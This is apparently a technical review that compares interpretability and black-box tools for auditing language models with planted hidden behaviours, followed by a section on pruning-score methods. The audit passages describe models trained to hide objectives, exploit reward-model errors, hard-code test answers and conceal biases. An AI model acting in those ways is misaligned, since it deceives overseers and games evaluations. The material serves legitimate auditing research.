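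Black-box tools did much better, but only when the agent had help using them. One of them, text completion, has the target continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Another has it write the user's next message, and a third lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply. When the agent used these tools by itself, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than without them. Sheshadri and colleagues then built scaffolded versions, in which another language model writes a varied set of inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. With these versions, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs using text completion, 53.2% using the user-message tool and 51.6% using the reply-opening tool.

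Most of that gain came from the models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs. This is unsurprising, since these models have memorised incriminating documents and the tool prompts them to write similar text. On the hardest group of models, trained on conversations with stronger concealment, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points.

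For some behaviours, the agent's success depended heavily on which tool it had. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws, and the default agent discovered this in one run out of 16. The agent succeeded in eight runs with the SAE, which turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with the activation oracle. Scaffolded text completion did at least as well, with 15. Two other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this, but when the models wrote the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and succeeded in 15 runs on one model and 14 on the other.

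### Why an informative tool may not help the agent

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues applied them to some of the test models without an agent and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often neglect a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On behaviours that the scaffolded version of this tool reliably revealed, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. Agents that could write the start of the target's reply often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

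Tools can also distract an agent from a method that works. In one condition, the agent could read summaries of conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program whose default scenarios mostly concern sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent did, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The default agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but agents with the summaries did so in only 37. The honesty vector caused a similar problem by making models admit to faults they didn't have.

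Even when agents see relevant evidence, they may not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE features included ones for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents misread it as sycophancy.

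This last problem explains why testing a tool by itself gives such optimistic results. A judge who knows the planted behaviour only has to recognise it in the tool's output, while an agent has to think of it from among all the things that might be wrong with a model. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Whether better questions would have been enough

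An agent with a white-box tool may beat one without it for a reason unrelated to the model's internals. Suppose a model approves loans based on the applicant's postcode. An agent with a gradient method discovers this, and an agent without one doesn't. If the model would have named the postcode when asked for a reason, the comparison has mostly measured the second agent's failure to ask. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*.

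They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the inputs and answers the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation of its answers, and $W$ the output of the white-box tool. The auditor has to predict the model's yes-or-no answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. Write $A_0$ for the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach without the tool, and $A_1$ for the highest it could reach with it. Zhong and colleagues show that

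$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for someone who already has the earlier answers, the explanation and the new input. If it is zero, the tool can't improve the best prediction. If it is 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, the improvement is at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, which is 10 percentage points.

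According to the inequality, extra information never hurts an ideal predictor. Real agents, however, did much worse with the honesty vector. They can also gain from a tool that adds no information, if the tool presents something already in the transcript more clearly. A measured uplift therefore doesn't prove that the information was available only inside the model.

Zhong and colleagues controlled for the confounder by varying how well the target model explained its decisions. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten listed facts, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and other features. Each copy followed its own randomly generated decision tree, which checked between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to state the true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give confident reasons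 based on facts that played no part in the decision, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

The auditor saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 inputs. The table shows the percentage of answers they predicted correctly. Relevance patching (RelP) refines gradient attribution.

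| Information beyond the ten answers | No explanation training | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

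Asking models for a reason was the best method when their explanations were truthful. When explanations were missing or misleading, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable gain.

Gradient methods were better at finding the relevant facts than these modest gains suggest. On a score out of 100 that penalises both missing facts and wrongly included ones, agents with RelP scored 78.4 on the models without explanation training, while agents with only the ten answers scored 61.6. But predicting a decision also requires knowing the cut-off for each fact. An agent may learn that horsepower matters without learning whether the cut-off is 150 or 200, and ten examples are often too few to tell. With only three examples, the agent needed more help, and RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points.

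The scores from the tools that failed mostly reflected something other than the model's rule. Zhong and colleagues took the importance scores that each tool gave to the facts about a car and measured what made those scores vary. For RelP, whether a fact was part of the model's rule accounted for 56% of the variation, after allowing for which fact it was and its value. For the logit lens, this figure was 2%, while which fact it was accounted for 47%. The activations represent the car's colour whether or not the model uses it to decide, so a tool that only reads activations, like a probe, can detect the colour even when the model doesn't use it. A gradient comes closer to measuring whether the model uses it.

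Even the gradient result is open to doubt. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program with no access to the model's internals. It collected decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their predictions by vote. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanation training and 78.5% on those with misleading explanations, where it came close to RelP. Much of RelP's lead may therefore come from how little the language model learned from the ten answers. However, the program was built on the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not have.

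### Behaviours that nobody planted

Both of these benchmarks use models that researchers deliberately altered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour in ordinary models, using mostly real conversations between people and chatbots. Their procedure, called CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Run the target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts.
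2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, rerunning the target each time to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.
4. Have a judge decide how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, because the rounded part runs from 0 to 9. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b` without changing the calculation, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also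 produced the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Gemma was relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Each investigation supplies claims known to be true or false. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues kept a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed the rate by no more than 15. The false claims are plausible because each was an idea the investigating agent had thought worth testing.

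A predictor then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. Each score below is the probability that the predictor ranked a random true claim above a random false one, measured over 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
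|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

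After using a tool, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, mostly to predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues searched the corresponding NLA explanations and found an explicit statement that one caused the other in three cases (0.6%). Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

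The NLA explanations sometimes misled the predictor. In one conversation about streaming on Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Before using the NLA, the predictor thought that changing this default would probably eliminate the behaviour. The NLA explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor then concluded that the change would make no difference. When the default was changed, the behaviour disappeared.

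### A planted objective that NLAs helped to find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, report the clearest positive result. They gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the model from Anthropic's blind auditing game. The model's hidden objective is to exploit errors in reward models. In each run, the agent had some combination of conversation with the model, an NLA, an SAE and a tool for searching the training data. The NLA and the SAE were trained only on general text, without the invented documents that describe the errors.

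Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA identified the objective in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found explanations that linked the chocolate to known errors in reward models. The SAE showed separate features for individual quirks but nothing that connected them. It didn't reliably help in any condition.

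A 12% success rate can be useful because an auditor can run the agent many times. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be 72% at a 12% success rate and 26% at 3%. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

The NLA added less when the agent had other good evidence. It raised success for agents that could search all the training data, but not for those that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the quirks had in common, and did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

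The scoring may favour the NLA. To succeed, a report had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier version of the scoring undervalued evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the model knows. But an agent restricted to conversation would need the model to reveal this knowledge, and the researchers had trained it not to. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether such an agent could have guessed the objective from behaviour alone.

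### How researchers planted the behaviour

A planted behaviour may leave traces that a naturally acquired one would not. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in small models by several methods and adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how well tools worked should then reflect the planting method rather than the strength of the quirk.

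Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that the researchers had trained directly. The researchers then used those models as teachers and trained fresh student models on their replies. In the students, the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%, and it was only 5.6% when the teacher had learned its quirk through preference training. One possible explanation is that the unnatural style of the specially written training data leaves a trace in the model, which a student doesn't pick up from its teacher's replies alone.

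A common remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data, but this was unreliable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and changed little in the other four. The order of the training data hardly mattered. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways. Their models have only about a billion weights and the quirks are trivial, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

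Planting can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had no explanation training and found that they had become worse at ordinary conversation. Some gave no reason at all when asked to explain a decision, which handicaps an auditor who relies on questions. The researchers used preference training to retrain these models to follow the same rules, which did less damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most of their general ability. The logit lens may therefore have failed in Pando partly because of how the models were made.

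Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions. One was a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. White-box tools helped an agent identify this racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at identifying a bias about age. Without white-box tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning often mentioned the bias. The relation between detection and damage to a model's abilities also varied. Among models with the racial bias, a relative of the logit lens revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge. Among models with a bias about women, it revealed less in those that had kept more conversational ability. These correlations don't establish that damage was the cause.

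The traces left by planting may also explain why the same kinds of tools could help in auditing games and fail on CHIVE. In the Taboo models, the secret word appears in the activations but not in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The reward-model errors stood out in the same way when the model was only writing a recipe. In the `randomNum` case, nothing is out of place because the parameter names are in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out that they matter.

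### Finding a behaviour and predicting its cause

The tests also set different tasks. In AuditBench and the NLA benchmark, the agent has to discover what is wrong with a model. In CHIVE, it already knows the behaviour and has to judge whether a proposed cause is real. A tool might be good for suggesting ideas but poor for choosing between them, which would explain why the NLA succeeded in a discovery test but failed in CHIVE.

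Karvonen and colleagues doubt that suggesting explanations is the hard part once someone has noticed a behaviour. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the help of NLAs, including the unexpected replies in Russian. They described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations, repeating this ten times. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

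This weakens the claim that investigators needed the NLA to think of mistranslated training data. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and may have chosen details that pointed to them. The NLA's repeated references to Russian also indicated which explanation to check first, which a list of guesses doesn't do.

Sheshadri and colleagues concluded the opposite, that confirming a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. Both views can be right, because an AuditBench agent starts without knowing that anything is odd, while a CHIVE predictor starts with a specific mistake in a specific conversation. The distinction can't explain everything, though, because black-box tools beat white-box ones in AuditBench, where the task was also to discover something unknown.

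### Reading without intervening

The CHIVE predictors could only read the target's activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out editing the prompt because that would reveal the answer, and they ruled out steering and activation patching because those come close to revealing it. These restrictions were necessary for a fair test, but they excluded the tools best suited to questions about causes. The three remaining tools all describe what an activation contains, and tools of that kind also failed in Pando. Gradient attribution succeeded in Pando but was not one of the tools in CHIVE, so the two results are compatible.

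Real auditors don't have this restriction, though intervening doesn't always work, as the honesty vector showed. When an auditor can rerun the model, the main alternative to a white-box tool is to make an edit and measure its effect directly. A complete CHIVE investigation does this for each edit and costs about one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

Internal tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its behavior. Nobody can score a tool directly on such questions, because the answers are unknown. Karvonen and colleagues argue that questions with known answers are the best available substitute, and that a tool's failure on them is a bad sign for the harder cases.

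## Pruning a trained model to make it smaller

Pruning is easier to evaluate than an audit, because anyone can measure how large, fast and accurate the smaller model is. An engineer has to decide what to remove, how to score it, how much to remove, whether to retrain the model afterwards and what to measure. Interpretability tools are mostly used for scoring, where the alternatives are much simpler formulas. The tools sometimes outperform these formulas on a task the engineer cares about, but not reliably.

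### What to remove

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights scattered across the network, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Unstructured pruning usually does less damage for the same number of weights removed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains this by comparing Wanda, a popular pruning method, with a version that deletes whole heads. When ordinary Wanda zeroes half of the weights, every head keeps its most important weights and still works. Deleting a head removes everything it could have added to the residual stream.

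Unstructured pruning does not save memory by itself, because a zero takes up as much room as any other number. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each occupies about 34 megabytes even if half of them are zero, and an ordinary processor still carries out the multiplications. To save memory, the engineer has to store the model in another format. One option is to keep only the nonzero weights, plus one bit per position to record where they belong. This takes an average of 9 bits per weight instead of 16 when half the weights are zero, and 13.8 bits when 20% are zero.

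Making a model faster is harder. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* that unstructured pruning often brings no speed-up on standard hardware, because the zeros form no regular pattern. A compromise is to keep exactly two weights in every group of four, a pattern some graphics processors can use to run faster.

Structured pruning saves no memory or computation until the pruned components are deleted from the model. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library for finding circuits and using them to edit models. Its pruning command sets the chosen components to zero but leaves every matrix the same shape. A separate export command then writes a copy of the model without them. Removing an MLP neuron means deleting its input and output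 weights, which shrinks two matrices. Attention heads are harder to remove because, in many recent models, several heads share some of their weights, and the shared weights have to stay as long as any remaining head uses them.

Whole layers are the easiest parts to remove, but the effect depends on the type of layer. Tropeano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Mistral 7B, in which removing eight attention layers lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight MLP layers lowered it to 53.4%. Attention layers also store information about every earlier token during text generation, so removing them saves memory on long texts.

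### Scores based on weights and their inputs

The classical score comes from *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), by LeCun, Denker and Solla. Suppose we change each weight $w_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$. A second-order expansion gives the approximate change in the loss:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne j} H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$, $H_{ii}$ is its curvature, and $H_{ij}$ describes how changes to two weights interact. Training pushes the loss towards a minimum, where the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum disappears. The classical method also ignores the interactions. Deleting a weight means setting $\delta_i = -w_i$, which leaves

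$$s_i = \frac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2$$

Deleting a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 400 therefore raises the loss by about 2, while deleting a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1 raises it by only about 0.5.

Ignoring the interactions between weights can lead to serious errors. Suppose two weights of 1 receive identical inputs, and every entry of $H$ is 1. Deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, so the scores add up to 1, but deleting both raises the loss by 2. If the weights are 1 and −1 instead, their contributions cancel, and deleting both leaves the loss unchanged.

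Computing curvature for billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so engineers often use magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. This gives the same ranking as the classical score only if all the curvatures are equal, and in practice they aren't. For example, a large weight may have low curvature because it comes from a neuron that is rarely active.

Wanda corrects for this by multiplying the size of each weight by the strength of its input. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) states the score as

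$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ lists the values that input $j$ takes over a sample of text, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight of 0.1 with an input norm of 50 scores 5, and a weight of 1 with an input norm of 2 scores 2. If one of them has to go, magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.1 and Wanda removes the weight of 1.

Wanda in effect applies the classical rule to each layer separately. If we define the loss as half the squared change in a layer's output, the curvature for a weight is $\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$, and the classical score becomes half the square of the Wanda score, $\frac{1}{2}S_{ij}^2$. In the example, that gives 12.5 and 2, so the ranking is the same. Wanda needs no gradients, but it doesn't account for whether later layers use the output it preserves.

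The Taylor score $|g_i w_i|$ estimates how much deleting the weight $w_i$ would change the loss on a particular task. It is useful because a model trained on general text is not at a minimum of that loss, so the slopes $g_i$ are not zero. Newer methods for language models still build on Taylor expansions, including *D2Prune* by Xiong, Liu and colleagues.

### Scores from interpretability tools

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share of the credit among its inputs. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, its input $i$ receives

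$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$. If the neuron's relevance is 8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to its total, they receive 6 and 2. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, average such scores over sample texts and remove the weights with the least relevance.

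Another approach is to measure the effect of ablation directly. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) switch off one attention head at a time and record how much the loss rises on a sample of reasoning problems. They rescale these increases to factors ranging from 1 for the least important head to 10 for the most important, then multiply the size of each weight by its head's factor. A weight of 0.2 in the most important head therefore outranks a weight of 1 in the least important. MLP weights don't belong to any head, so they get the average factor of the heads in their layer. This is a crude substitute, because MLPs hold most of the weights in these models.

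Circuit-based scores rank components by how much they contribute to one behaviour. Several of them use attribution patching, which Cirillo and colleagues describe as a first-order Taylor estimate, so they are closely related to the generic Taylor score. The Taylor score estimates the effect of setting a component's output to zero, whereas attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing it with the component's output on a contrasting prompt. A component that does the same thing on both prompts therefore scores zero under attribution patching, even if the model can't work without it. This is reasonable for explaining how the model distinguishes the two prompts, but it could be a poor guide to what is safe to delete. IBCircuit, another method in CircuitKIT, needs no contrasting prompt. It learns a mask that switches off as much of the model as possible while preserving performance on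 the task.

### Comparing them with generic scores

Hatefi and colleagues compared LRP with Wanda and magnitude pruning by zeroing half the weights in three Llama models, without retraining. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over a range of tasks.

| Score | TinyLlama | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 48.7 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| Magnitude | 41.4 | 51.3 | 38.8 |
| Wanda | 45.5 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
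| LRP | 44.7 | 54.7 | 55.2 |

LRP and Wanda both did much better than magnitude pruning. Wanda was slightly ahead on all three models and doesn't need a backward pass, but LRP overtook it when Hatefi and colleagues computed the scores from more text. LRP was also better at isolating the weights needed for a single narrow task, which is useful for studying circuits or removing an unwanted behaviour.

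Sheth and colleagues report better results for their head-based score, at least for light pruning. They compared it with Wanda on grade-school maths (GSM8K), multi-step common-sense reasoning (StrategyQA) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Weights removed | Score | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
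| None | | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| 10% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| 10% | Head-based | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| 20% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 |
| 20% | Head-based | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 |
| 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 |
| 50% | Head-based | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 |

The measurements seem unreliable, which casts doubt on the large lead of 27 points on the science questions at 20% sparsity. With Wanda, the model did better at maths after losing 20% of its weights than after losing 10%. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored about 34% on the science questions after light pruning with either method, but after losing half its weights it got 44.7% with Wanda and 52.6% with the head-based score. Sheth and colleagues counted an answer only if it appeared in the required format on the last line, so changes in formatting may explain some of these jumps. The head-based method also works best at sparsity levels where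 unstructured zeros save little memory and usually no time.

CircuitKIT provides the most direct test of circuit scores. Seth and colleagues zeroed 30% of the attention heads and MLP components in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, choosing them by a different score each time, and did not retrain the model. They then measured its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Before pruning, the model had an accuracy of 75.5% and a perplexity of 11.

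| Score | Type | Accuracy retained | Resulting accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Generic | 102.7% | 77.5% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% | 74.4% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% | 70.0% | 56 |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% | 65.4% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% | 43.1% | 36 |
| Random | Control | 51.9% | 39.2% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% | 37.9% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | Generic | 50.1% | 37.8% | 3,335 |
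| Wanda | Generic | 50.1% | 37.8% | 13,000 |

EAP is attribution patching. EAP-IG and EAP-GP each average its gradient along a different path between the two prompts. CD-T instead splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts.

The best circuit score came close to the Taylor score but did not beat it, and the worst did no better than removing components at random. "Accuracy retained" also understates the failures. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes, so a model that always answered yes would score 62%, only slightly below EAP, and one that always answered no would score 38%, the same as Wanda and magnitude. Even the Taylor model, which could still answer this kind of question, had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity more than eight times that of the original.

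Circuits that scored higher as explanations tended to be worse guides to pruning. Across ten scores, the rank correlation between a circuit's faithfulness under patching and the accuracy retained after pruning was −0.78. One possible reason is that the faithfulness test replaces activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, so those components still supply realistic signals, whereas pruning silences them. But these results come from one model, one task and one seed, and Seth and colleagues report that the sign of the correlation changed between tasks.

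Wanda's poor result here is consistent with its good result in the experiment by Hatefi and colleagues, because that experiment removed single weights and this one removed whole components. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), an audit of methods for ranking neurons, found that Wanda's ranking was inverted on LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, so the neurons it rated lower mattered more. Wanda's rankings were also the most stable in the audit, with a rank correlation of 0.9998, which shows that a highly repeatable score can still be wrong.

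Interpretability-based scores have no general advantage for making a model smaller. They are more promising when the model only has to do one kind of task and the engineer can compute the scores on examples of that task. But a generic Taylor score can use the same examples, so it belongs in any comparison.

### Choosing what the score measures

Even a good scoring method can fail if it measures the wrong output. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated each attention head in models that reason in writing before they answer, and measured how much the loss rose. When the loss is measured on the final answer, removing a head hardly affects it, because the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning already and only has to copy it. The resulting ranking protects one or a few heads and orders the rest almost arbitrarily.

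Mishra compared pruning heads by the loss on the final answer with pruning them by the loss on the reasoning. In two models with 1.5 billion weights, pruning by the final answer left accuracy on GSM8K 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than pruning the same number of heads by the reasoning. The results for two larger models were too noisy to show which method was better. Magnitude pruning did even worse than pruning by the final answer, leaving one of the small models with an accuracy of about 1%.

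Scores were less reliable for smaller components. When Mishra ranked single MLP neurons twice, using separate halves of the data, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. The classical score also leaves out interactions between neurons, which can make the effect of removing a group differ from the sum of its members' separate effects. In 45 of 50 groups, the separate effects summed to a fall in loss, but removing the whole group raised it.

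Mishra also tried to isolate the components that matter only for reasoning by subtracting each component's importance on other text. This made the ranking worse. Removing the neurons that seemed specific to reasoning damaged reasoning less than removing the neurons with the highest overall importance, which suggests that reasoning depends largely on components the model also uses for other text.

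### How much to remove and whether to retrain

Accuracy often holds up at first, then drops suddenly, so a test at one sparsity level can be misleading. Mishra had to remove heads one at a time to see how accuracy declined in the smaller models. Even with the better ranking, removing 12% to 15% of the heads halved accuracy at maths. The translation model described earlier tolerated much deeper cuts, so an amount of pruning that is safe for one model and task may severely damage performance on another. An engineer should plot accuracy against the amount removed and stop well before the drop.

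*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) supports the earlier advice to update the scores after each round of cuts. The experiment removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3 8B. A common method removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input, on the assumption that they do little. The paper instead scored layers by their effect on task accuracy. On eight tasks, recomputing these scores as layers were removed worked better than every method that scored the layers only once, at the start.

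None of the main comparisons above included retraining. They show which score to prune by for the least immediate damage, but pruning by another score might give a better model after retraining. Retraining can recover some of the lost performance, but it produces a new model that needs testing again.

SparseGPT, an older method, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion without fully retraining the model. In the earlier example of two weights of 1 with identical inputs, deleting one and raising the other to 2 leaves the output unchanged. Sheth and colleagues describe SparseGPT as stronger than Wanda but more computationally demanding, and did not test it.

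Engineers can also shrink a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A bad ranking does less harm here than in pruning, because low-ranked components lose precision instead of being removed. In CircuitKIT's quantization experiments, a test that sets everything outside the circuit to zero predicted how much accuracy the model kept, with a correlation of 0.73 across nine scores, while the circuit's faithfulness under patching did not.

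### Losses that average accuracy hides

Two models can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. Suppose that 1% of a test set consists of unusual cases, and pruning cuts accuracy on them from 80% to 40%. An improvement of about 0.4 points on everything else would keep the average unchanged.

Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, developed a way to find such cases in image classifiers. They trained a group of unpruned networks and a group of pruned ones, and recorded each group's most common prediction for every image. If the two predictions differed, they counted the image as affected by pruning. Using groups makes it less likely that the difference is chance variation between two training runs. The method does not need the correct labels, so engineers can also use it on new data. The affected images were more likely to be unusual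 or noisy.

Measurements on language models show similar gaps. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 32 or 36 layers each, and tested them on eight datasets. Removing eight layers usually cost less than 6 points of accuracy. They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its actual accuracy. They sorted predictions into ten groups $B_l$ by confidence and computed

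$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{l=1}^{10} \frac{|B_l|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_l) - \mathrm{conf}(B_l)\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in a group. If a model is 90% confident about a group of answers and gets 75% of them right, that group has an error of 15 points. Calibration generally got worse in the Mistral and Llama models as they lost layers, sometimes while accuracy was stable. In the Qwen models it improved on sentiment tasks, possibly because confidence and accuracy fell together.

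Pruning also affected explanations of the models' answers. Tropeano and colleagues used LIME, a black-box attribution method, to rank the words in each input by importance, then deleted the top-ranked words and measured how far the model's confidence fell. A large fall suggests that the explanation found words the model relied on. When they removed one attention layer from Llama 3 8B, its accuracy on BoolQ only fell from 82.1% to 82.0%, but the average fall in confidence shrank from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, the average fall rose again to 0.342. Changes in overall confidence can affect this measure, so the result doesn't prove that the model was reasoning differently, but it suggests that an explanation checked on the original model may not hold for the pruned one, and that auditors should examine the version people will use.

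Perplexity is not a safe substitute for these tests. When Sheth and colleagues pruned Llama 3 to 20% sparsity, the head-based score gave worse perplexity than Wanda (9.6 against 8.7) but far better results on the science questions. In CircuitKIT, the model pruned with EAP-IG had the best perplexity of any pruned model but answered fewer than half of the BoolQ questions correctly.

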